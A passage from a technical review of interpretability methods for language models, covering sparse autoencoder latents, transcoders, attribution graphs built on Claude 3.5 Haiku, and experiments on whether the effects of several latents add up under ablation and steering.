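| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. The edited classifier came close to that rate, and after retraining on the original, unbalanced data, it matched the performance of one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons helped much less, even though Marks and colleagues gave that method an advantage by choosing neurons for their effect on gender in the balanced test data. They had also planned to select neurons by interpreting them, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

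This is among the clearest practical successes for SAE latents, and it depended on interpreting them correctly. Using the balanced data to help choose 55 latents gave no better accuracy on profession than human judgement did. However, the people judging the latents had designed the test and knew to look for gender. A subtler bias would be harder to spot. The edit also used only the list of important latents, so it is evidence for their labels and their effects on the output, but it doesn't test the circuit's connections between them.

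### Transcoders

Another approach is to replace the MLP with a transcoder, which has the same two equations as an SAE but takes the MLP's input and is trained to reproduce the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders with the usual squared error and L1 penalty.

Each transcoder latent has an encoder vector, which is applied to the residual stream before the MLP, and a decoder direction, which gives the latent's part of the MLP's output. When transcoders replace all the MLPs, the only nonlinear step between one latent and the next is the latents' activation rule. The direct contribution of latent i to the input of a later latent j is again f_i × (d_i · e_j), where f_i is the activation of latent i, d_i is its decoder direction, and e_j is the encoder vector of latent j. Indirect contributions pass through other latents in a chain of these steps.

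The dot product d_i · e_j doesn't depend on the text, so a researcher can use it to answer the question about surnames. They can list every earlier latent whose dot product with e_j is large and check whether any of them represent English surnames. For a latent in the first layer, they can use the dot products of e_j with the token embeddings instead. For one such latent in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest dot products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

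Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether these connections are informative by trying to identify latents without seeing any text that activates them. For a latent in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, they traced the strongest contributions on a hidden text. These came from latents for semicolons at the current token, and from latents for an opening parenthesis, surnames, and years such as 1973 at earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because they guessed before reading the activating texts, those texts could have proved them wrong, which is rarely true when someone reads the texts before looking at the weights.

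They also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research had traced much of this to one MLP. In the transcoder for that MLP, a few latents recovered most of the original performance. Each responds to years in a certain range and promotes the years after it. It took many more neurons to get the same result. But keeping a 24th latent, which promoted all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. A transcoder can therefore contain latents that make it worse at imitating the MLP on a particular task.

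Transcoders, which replace the MLP, have latents about as interpretable as those of SAEs. In a blind comparison on Pythia 410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents. Transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs at the same sparsity, though the learning rate had been tuned for transcoders.

### Large dot products that never matter

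The model may not use a connection that exists in the weights. Millions of decoder directions share one residual stream, so many overlap with the encoder vectors of unrelated latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) examined the strongest connections of a latent that promotes names of games, and many led to latents with no clear relation to games. If two latents are never active on the same text, even a large dot product between them has no effect.

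They therefore weighted each dot product by how the latents behave on real text:

weighted connection = (d_i · e_j) × average of (f_i × f_j) / average of f_j

The fraction is latent i's average activation, weighted toward tokens where latent j is strongly active. A dot product of 3 gives 0 if the two latents are never active together, while a dot product of 0.1 gives 0.4 if the fraction is 4. Ranking latents by this value removed many of the unrelated ones from the list for games. However, the formula gives 0 to an important inhibitory connection if latent i always switches latent j off, because the two are never active together.

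### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph avoids this difficulty by describing the model's computation on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built theirs from a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder column for each. To contribute directly to a latent at layer 6, a latent at layer 3 uses the sum of its columns for layers 3, 4 and 5. If those columns have dot products of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with the later latent's encoder vector, an activation of 2 again contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

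The extra columns shorten the graphs. Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and an ordinary transcoder needs a new latent for each step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version had latents only in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may misrepresent the model. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening one another from layer to layer, and the cross-layer graph omits that process even if the model uses it.

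To build a graph, a researcher runs the original model on the prompt and then rewrites the computation with three changes:

- The transcoder's latents replace the MLPs, and an error node at each layer and token adds whatever they failed to reproduce.
- Every attention head keeps the attention weights it had in the original run.
- Every normalisation step keeps the divisor it had in the original run.

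With the attention weights and divisors fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error nodes. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and each edge combines the direct path with all paths through attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the source of their content is unexplained.

The rewritten model gives exactly the original output on this prompt only because the error nodes make up every difference. The match is therefore no evidence that the latents produce the output in the way the graph shows.

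A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the edges into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, and define the strength of a path as the product of its edges. If latents for Dallas supply 0.5 of the input to a latent for Texas, which in turn supplies 0.4 of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.2. With A as the table of rescaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

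A + A² + A³ + …

Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. Researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand. The grouping is subjective, but latents are often too narrow to use individually. For example, among 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no latent was active on all 12.

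### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

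The main steps in the graph are as follows:

1. Latents for "Dallas" activate a group of latents related to Texas.
2. Latents for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general.
3. The Texas group and the capital group both activate latents that promote "Austin" in particular.
4. These raise the logit for "Austin", as do the Texas and capital groups directly.

The graph also has positive edges directly from the Dallas latents to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

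The labels are approximate. One of the Texas latents is active on texts about the state's law and government, which have little to do with this question. It matters here only because its decoder columns point partly towards Austin. A latent's most specific label can therefore poorly describe its role in a given prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups and labels, then tested them in the original model. They inhibited each group by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values.

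| Group inhibited | Effect on other groups | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "Austin" groups fall, capital group barely changes | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | Capital-naming and "Austin" groups fall, Texas group barely changes | not described separately |
| Capital-naming | not described separately | Words that aren't capitals |

They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with latents for California and Sacramento. When they inhibited the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed a much stronger intervention.

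Some of these results were almost certain to match the predictions, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect before that layer must agree with the graph. A fall in the Texas latents when the researchers inhibit the Dallas latents may be one such result. The model's answer comes after the chosen layer, and Lindsey and colleagues consider that answer the most important check.

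The swap is strong evidence that the model can go from a representation of the state to its capital. It is weaker evidence about how much the model relies on that step without intervention, since a strong push towards California might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that normally used the shortcut. The drop in "Austin" after inhibiting Dallas doesn't show how much each route contributes either, because both start from Dallas.

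According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step circuit in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of transcoder latents. To automate what people had done by hand, *ADAG* sorts the units into 64 groups by what drives them and what they affect, then has a language model describe each group. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) studies Gemma 2 2B with a public cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million latents. It has a language model write four or five variants of a prompt that keep the sentence structure but change the places or concepts, so researchers can see which latents change with them.

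### Why some answers need an intermediate step

A latent's input in an attribution graph is a sum of contributions, which also limits what the latent can detect in one step. Suppose a latent receives one contribution from each number in an addition problem. Its input for 1 + 4 plus its input for 2 + 3 must equal its input for 1 + 3 plus its input for 2 + 4, because each side contains the same four contributions. If the latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

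In Ameisen and colleagues' graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, some latents respond only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These latents activate others for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the rough size of the sum, and the two paths together activate latents for 95.

Inhibiting the latents for a final 6 changed the whole path that computes the last digit but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 would follow if the model had added the second number's final digit to itself (9 + 9 = 18), but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the latents for a final 9 are inhibited, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact answers.

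### How closely the replacement matches the model

The Dallas prompt is one of the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is informal, but few other studies of circuits report how often the method failed.

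A stricter test is to run the transcoder in place of the MLPs without any error nodes, so that mistakes in one layer carry over to the next. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a 10-million-latent transcoder on an 18-layer research model. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases.

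*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match of 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of the paper's memory tasks. The two figures measure the same thing on very different prompts, so the higher one doesn't mean that transcoders have nearly solved the problem. Fidelity on a particular task is the relevant figure for a researcher who wants to explain that task.

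Two other scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient and measures how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error node.

| Study and dictionary | Replacement score | Completeness score |
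|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, separate transcoder per layer, one prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer transcoder, same prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge*, cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, separate limit for each layer | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, one limit shared by all layers | 0.617 | 0.902 |

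The rows from different studies aren't comparable, because the models and prompts differ. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored graphs for 100 prompts and gave both versions a budget of 360 active latents per token. Letting the layers share that budget improved one score by only 0.04 and the other by only 0.008.

The computing resources needed for this method have fallen more than its errors have. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Researchers without such hardware can use transcoders that others have trained. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) released an open-source library that builds the graphs and runs interventions, and that is also available through Neuronpedia.

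*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that the replacement score measures the wrong thing. The score depends on how well each transcoder reconstructs its MLP's output, but researchers need a replacement that behaves like the original as a whole, including when they alter it. The paper measures this by comparing the two models' predictions. It also describes many transcoder latents as "neurons in disguise".

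Altering the model is the harder test of these graphs, and the results are mixed. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in the graph and measured how later latents changed. The graph's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also compared the effects of the same changes in the original model and the rewritten one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

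Sometimes the error nodes hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. Text like this is rare in training data, and the transcoder reconstructs it badly. Safety researchers would most want explanations for unusual prompts like this one.

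Graphs of active latents also omit latents whose inactivity affects the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some latents promote "can't answer" responses, and latents for familiar names suppress them. If the model makes up an answer about a partly familiar name, the reason may be that the "can't answer" latents were inactive, which the graph would not show. Researchers found the "can't answer" latents by comparing prompts about a real person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

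### Where the model looks

Because the graphs keep the original attention weights, they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph correctly shows that latents for the earlier "Sally" raised the logit for "Sally". But it leaves out the more interesting fact that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt", since that happened in the attention scores.

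The omission is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which the model correctly answers with option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to latents active near the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues searched separately and found three latents that seem to mark the correct option, then confirmed through interventions that these latents affect the answer. They suspect that an attention head detects this mark, but the model could also tag "B" and "1945" with a shared identifier, as in the proposals for binding properties to objects.

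Latents can also explain attention scores. As in Liu and Deng's derivation, each pair of a latent i at the attending token and a latent j at an earlier token adds f_i × f_j × s_ij to the score. When "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", a large term might pair a latent for the current word "Aunt" with a latent on the earlier "Sally" that represents "the previous word was Aunt". Removing either latent would remove the term.

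Ameisen and colleagues proposed this kind of attribution as a next step in 2025. Its main drawback is the number of terms. With 200 active latents at each of two tokens, each head has 40,000 pairs, compared with 200 contributions to a single latent. Several heads may also perform one function together, and then no single head's pairs would explain it. Liu and Deng calculated the fixed scores s_ij for whole dictionaries, but only for SAE latents in one layer at a time, so their scores explain which tokens a head attends to but not how the latents in each pair became active.

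## Whether the effects of several latents add up

The contributions of latents add up in an attribution graph because the attention weights and normalisation divisors are held fixed. In the original model, both can change when a latent changes, and the MLPs also respond nonlinearly. The joint effect of two latents therefore may not equal the sum of their separately measured effects.

### Adding vectors and adding effects

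The effects of latents on the activation vector add exactly because the decoder is linear. Removing latents 1 and 2 together changes the vector by −f_1 d_1 − f_2 d_2, which is the sum of the two separate changes. Their effects on the output of later layers may not add, because those layers can be nonlinear. Suppose each latent adds 1 to the inputs of the same two neurons in a later MLP. The first neuron outputs its input unchanged. The second outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs twice the excess. With one latent active, the neurons output 1 and 0, for a total of 1. With both active, they output 2 and 2, for a total of 4, whereas the separate effects sum to 2.

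The table compares this reinforcing pair with a pair whose effects add exactly and a pair in which each latent is a backup for the other.

| Pair | Output with neither | With either alone | With both | Sum of the two single-ablation effects | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcing | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Backup | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Removing either latent of the reinforcing pair lowers the output from 4 to 1, so each seems to account for three quarters of the output, and the two together for 150%. In the backup pair, removing either latent alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

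### Keeping and removing subsets

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how far real latents depart from the additive case. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token, kept the contributions of some and removed those of the others. They left the rest of the activation vector unchanged, including the reconstruction error and any other active latents. They then ran the later layers and recorded one number from the output, such as the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one.

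An additive model predicts this number as a constant plus a fixed effect for each latent kept. The additivity residual is the share of the output's variance across subsets that the best such model can't explain:

residual = (average squared error of the best additive model) / (variance of the output)

For the reinforcing pair, the best additive model gives each latent an effect of 2, halfway between the 1 it adds alone and the 3 it adds when the other is present. With a constant of −0.5, the model predicts −0.5 for neither, 1.5 for either alone and 3.5 for both. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The four outputs (0, 1, 1 and 4) have a variance of 2.25, so the residual is 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11.

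The same 0.25 comes from the interaction between the two latents:

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2

When each latent has a 50% chance of being in the subset, a pair adds its squared interaction divided by 16 to the variance, which here is 4/16 = 0.25. With 16 latents, a pair's interaction is averaged over all combinations of the other 14, and groups of three or more can have interactions of their own. The residual is the share of variance due to all these interactions.

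Single-ablation effects can add up poorly even when the best additive model leaves a small residual. If we gave each latent of the reinforcing pair its single-ablation effect of 3, the predictions would be −2, 1, 1 and 4. The average squared error would be 1, which leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for the best additive model. The best additive model does better because it averages each latent's effect over the presence and absence of the other.

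Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, too many to test on every prompt. Ma and colleagues sampled 384, fitted the additive model to 256 of them and computed the residual on the other 128.

### How large the residuals are

The main experiments used layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each of three models, with 1,000 prompts for each behaviour. The table gives the median residuals.

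| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Naming the indirect object | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing two numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Additive models therefore explain about 92% to 98% of the variance at these layers. Recalling a fact had a higher residual than copying or agreement in all three models, but the other behaviours did not rank consistently across models.

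Ma and colleagues report medians for 57 settings, which include other layers and four smaller models. All 57 are positive, while a control with a purely linear output gave residuals of practically zero, which shows that the measurement works. Positive values were expected, since a squared error can't be negative and the later layers are known to be nonlinear, so the sizes of the medians are more informative than their sign.

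In eight of nine comparisons, the residual was larger at the early layer than at the late one. For copying in Mistral, for example, the median fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The exception was copying in Llama, where the residual rose from 0.200 to 0.256. Part of the general fall comes from the model rather than the SAEs, because fewer layers remain after a late layer to make the latents interact. A result from layer 22 is therefore a poor guide to layer 8 of the same model.

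The size of the change also matters. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. A smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so small interventions should generally combine more predictably than large ones. The combined effect would be much harder to predict if several latents were clamped to many times their usual maximum.

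### Random mixtures of the same latents

A low residual might mean only that the later layers are almost linear in that part of the activation space, in which case any other directions would also give a low residual. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that keeps the subspace and the total the same. In the earlier example with two sets of vectors, such a rotation would turn (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) into (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔).

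Suppose a later unit outputs the square of the first number in the vector. With the original contributions, that number is either 0 or 1, depending only on whether the first contribution is present, so the effects add exactly even though the unit is nonlinear. With the mixtures, keeping either one alone gives (⅔)², or 0.44. Keeping both gives (4/3)², or 1.78, which is twice the sum of the two separate outputs. So if later units each respond to only one direction in a set, effects can add in that set and interact in another.

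The SAE's own directions had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The table shows three of the largest gaps and the two smallest.

| Model and behaviour | SAE directions | Rotations | Prompts where the SAE was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Mistral, "he" or "she" | 0.0243 | 0.1411 | 98% |
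| Llama, comparing two numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing two numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

The last two rows are close to ties. These medians come from 100 prompts each, and some differ by a factor of two from the medians for the full 1,000 prompts. But the direction of the result is consistent, and it also held in all 33 comparisons across layers.

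The control shows that the choice of directions matters, because the SAE directions and the random mixtures lay in the same subspace and passed through the same later layers. This is good evidence that SAE training, which did not use the model's output, produced directions whose effects interact less in the later layers than those of random mixtures.

Random mixtures are an easy baseline to beat, though. In the example above, keeping the first two mixtures sets the first latent to 4/3 of its real activation, and keeping only the third sets it to −⅓ of that activation, a negative value that an SAE never produces. Some of the extra interaction may come from pushing the model into these unusual states. A harder test would use the columns of a second SAE trained from another seed. If both dictionaries had equally low residuals despite different columns, additivity would be weak evidence that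 either contained the model's own units.

### Adding terms for pairs

Ma and colleagues also fitted a pairwise model, which has an extra term for each of the 120 pairs among the 16 latents. These terms describe what later layers do with the activation vector, whereas the product terms that Koromilas and colleagues put in the decoder help to rebuild the vector itself.

Rank fidelity is the rank correlation between a model's predicted outputs and the measured outputs across the held-out subsets. It averaged 0.9782 for the additive model and 0.9959 for the pairwise model, and the pairwise model scored higher in all 18 combinations. The additive model already scored close to 1 because interactions often change the size of an effect without changing the order of the subsets. For the reinforcing pair, for example, the additive predictions have a residual of 0.11 but rank the subsets correctly.

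The gain is easier to see in a task such as choosing the best subset. On average, the subset that the additive model ranked first fell short of the true best by 2.7% of the full range of outputs. The pairwise model reduced this shortfall to 0.5%.

A model with 137 coefficients will usually fit better than one with 17, so Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 terms for randomly chosen groups of three latents. The pairwise model ranked held-out subsets better than the typical model with groups of three in all 18 combinations. Much of the interaction seems to be between pairs, at least in later layers. The share of the residual that pairs explained rose with depth in all nine comparisons.

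These models take a lot of compute because each applies to only one prompt. The pairwise model improved the ranking in 9 of the 18 combinations when fitted on 160 subsets and in all 18 when fitted on 224, but the estimated residual was still changing at 256. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of active latents. If 100 latents are active on a token, they form 4,950 pairs, so a full pairwise model would need thousands of runs for a single prompt.

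### Whether better reconstruction helps

Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B to see whether good reconstruction also makes joint effects easier to predict. Prompts with a higher additivity residual had more wrong predictions of whether removing a given subset of latents would raise or lower the output (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the behaviour). The correlations between reconstruction error and these wrong predictions ranged from −0.11 to −0.01.

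The paper reasonably concludes that the residual and the reconstruction error capture different things, but the comparison gives the residual an advantage. The residual and the prediction errors come from the same additive model on the same held-out subsets, so they should be related. The reconstruction error stays in the activation vector throughout the experiment, and there is little reason for its size to affect how the 16 latents combine.

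### Explanations that sum separate effects

Many explanations of a model's output are lists of latents and their effects. Judging by the residuals, such a list can work well for the strongest latents at one token in a later layer, if each effect is averaged over many subsets of latents. A list of single-ablation effects is less reliable because each effect is measured only with all the other latents present.

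Most explanations also involve many more than sixteen latents, and circuits often include latents at several tokens and layers. In Gemma 3 1B, the residual for comparing two numbers rose from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with 20, and it also rose for the other two behaviours tested.

When latents are in different layers, removing some can change others. Removing the Dallas latents, for example, also weakens the Texas latents, so adding the separate effects of the two groups counts part of the same influence twice. The design of Ma and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because all 16 latents are in one activation vector, so none of them can switch another on or off.

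An additive model that fits one prompt may also fail on another. Hoang and colleagues found that removing the same latent often has different effects in different texts. Ma and colleagues estimate the effects separately for each prompt, so their residual can be low even if the effects vary between prompts.

### Other joint ablations

To test whether the effects of several latents add up, a researcher has to remove them one at a time as well as together. Hoang and colleagues lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points by removing sets of latents together. These drops show that the sets matter to the tasks, but not whether the effects of the individual latents add up.

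In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) removed two French-specific latents from Gemma 2 2B, separately and together. In some layers, removing both raised the model's loss on French text by more than the sum of the separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, where the increases were mostly smaller, the joint effect was close to the sum. They call the relationship between the French latents synergistic.

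The loss function could produce this pattern even if the latents' effects on the logits add exactly. Suppose the correct token's logit is 3 above that of its only alternative, and each of two latents contributes 2 to this lead. Removing either latent alone raises the loss by 0.26, but removing both raises it by 1.26, more than twice the sum of the two separate increases. The excess comes only from converting logits into a loss. Smaller effects stay closer to additive, as they did on Japanese.

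Even for a single latent, the loss increases from removing two parts of its contribution may not add up to the increase from removing all of it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the contributions of 50 important latents into a part along the main direction of variation in the activation vectors and a part perpendicular to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the two parts separately gave total loss increases of 0.138 and 0.589, which sum to 0.727, while removing the whole contributions gave 0.825.

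*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a clearer case of interaction, though between attention heads rather than latents. GPT-2 small has heads that supply the indirect object in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and backup heads that take over when the usual ones are missing. Removing 11 of these heads together lowered the model's margin for the correct name by 1.30, while the drops from removing each one separately added up to 0.67. The previous objection doesn't apply here because these effects were measured on the margin, not the loss. The effects of removing 11 random heads were roughly additive.

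That contrast is a reason to be cautious about the low residuals for latents. Ma and colleagues chose latents by how active they were, while someone studying a circuit chooses units because they contribute to the same behaviour. A set chosen for a shared behaviour is more likely to include backups.

Redundancy can also be hard to distinguish from a small effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies latents at layer 9 of GPT-2 that each respond to one name, on the same task. Removing one latent lowered the correct name's lead by 0.67 on average when the latent's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. With 15 removed, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The paper infers that the model has redundant pathways, but the result is also compatible with effects that add perfectly. If each latent matters only for its own name, removing 15 may take away only one that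 is relevant to a given prompt, and a loss of 0.67 may be too small to change the answer.

### Steering with several latents

Steering vectors add exactly, but if they are not orthogonal, their sum can move the activation vector more or less along each one than the researcher chose, even before any later layer is involved. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between vectors for different tones of writing, which are not SAE decoder columns but have the same geometry. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so if both have length 1, adding them moves the activation vector only 0.55 along each. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had a similarity of 0.46, so adding them at the same length moves it 1.46 along each.

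Interventions also interact nonlinearly. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), which describes a toolkit for combining steering methods, cites these interactions as the main reason that each intervention's contribution is poorly understood.

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) show that steering with several latents can have a much larger effect than steering with one, whether helpful or harmful. They look for latents whose activation during generation correlates with success on a task, then add their decoder directions at the average strength seen in successful answers. The base version of Gemma 2 2B refused about 47% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Steering with the single best latent left this rate unchanged, while steering with one latent from each layer raised it to 74%. On school mathematics problems, the single latent barely lowered accuracy from 54%, but the combination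 lowered it to 40%, and its results varied greatly between runs.

Ma and colleagues applied their method to 16 of these latents, each from a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B and chosen for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They tested 1,024 combinations of the latents on 1,400 questions, using accuracy as the output.

| Model of the joint effect | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
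| Additive | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.779 |

The additive model does far worse here than in the experiments on removing latents, and even the pairwise model leaves much of the variance unexplained. The cause is uncertain because the experiments differ in several ways. Here the latents are in different layers, and the experiment adds directions to the model instead of removing contributions that were already there.

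Accuracy is also all-or-nothing on each question. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 1.5 below the top answer's, and each of two directions adds 1 to it. Accuracy is then 0 with neither direction, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both. The additivity residual is 0.33, although the effects on the logits add exactly. Recording the correct answer's logit on the same questions would show how much of the interaction arises inside the model.

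Adding pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.317 to 0.713 for chemistry but lowered it for economics, engineering, law and mathematics. The abstract claims improvements on five benchmarks, but the paper reports steering results only for MMLU-Pro. The latents may also be a weak test case, because most of the 16 probably had little useful effect on their own. When Cho and colleagues kept only the latents that improved Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy, 5 of 31 remained.

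Combinations work better when each group of latents has a distinct role in the answer. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B into groups if their activations rose and fell together over a prompt. They picked groups for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "currency of". They switched off the groups that matched the question and amplified others. When they amplified the groups for Nigeria and for official language, the model answered a question about China's currency with "English".

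| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two changes succeeded or failed independently, both would succeed about 89% of the time for countries and 74% for translation. The observed rates were 90% for countries and about 64% for translation. For countries, using only the most influential latent from each group lowered the joint success rate from 90% to 75%.

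These rates count correct answers, so they are a looser test than the additivity residual. The groups also required some manual selection, and the later layers received the SAE's reconstruction without its error added back. For verbs, nearly all the joint successes came from two relations, capitalising a word and giving its first letter. Some failures mixed the old and new instructions. For example, when the prompt asked for the opposite of "break" and the steering should have produced "Include", the model answered "Exclude".
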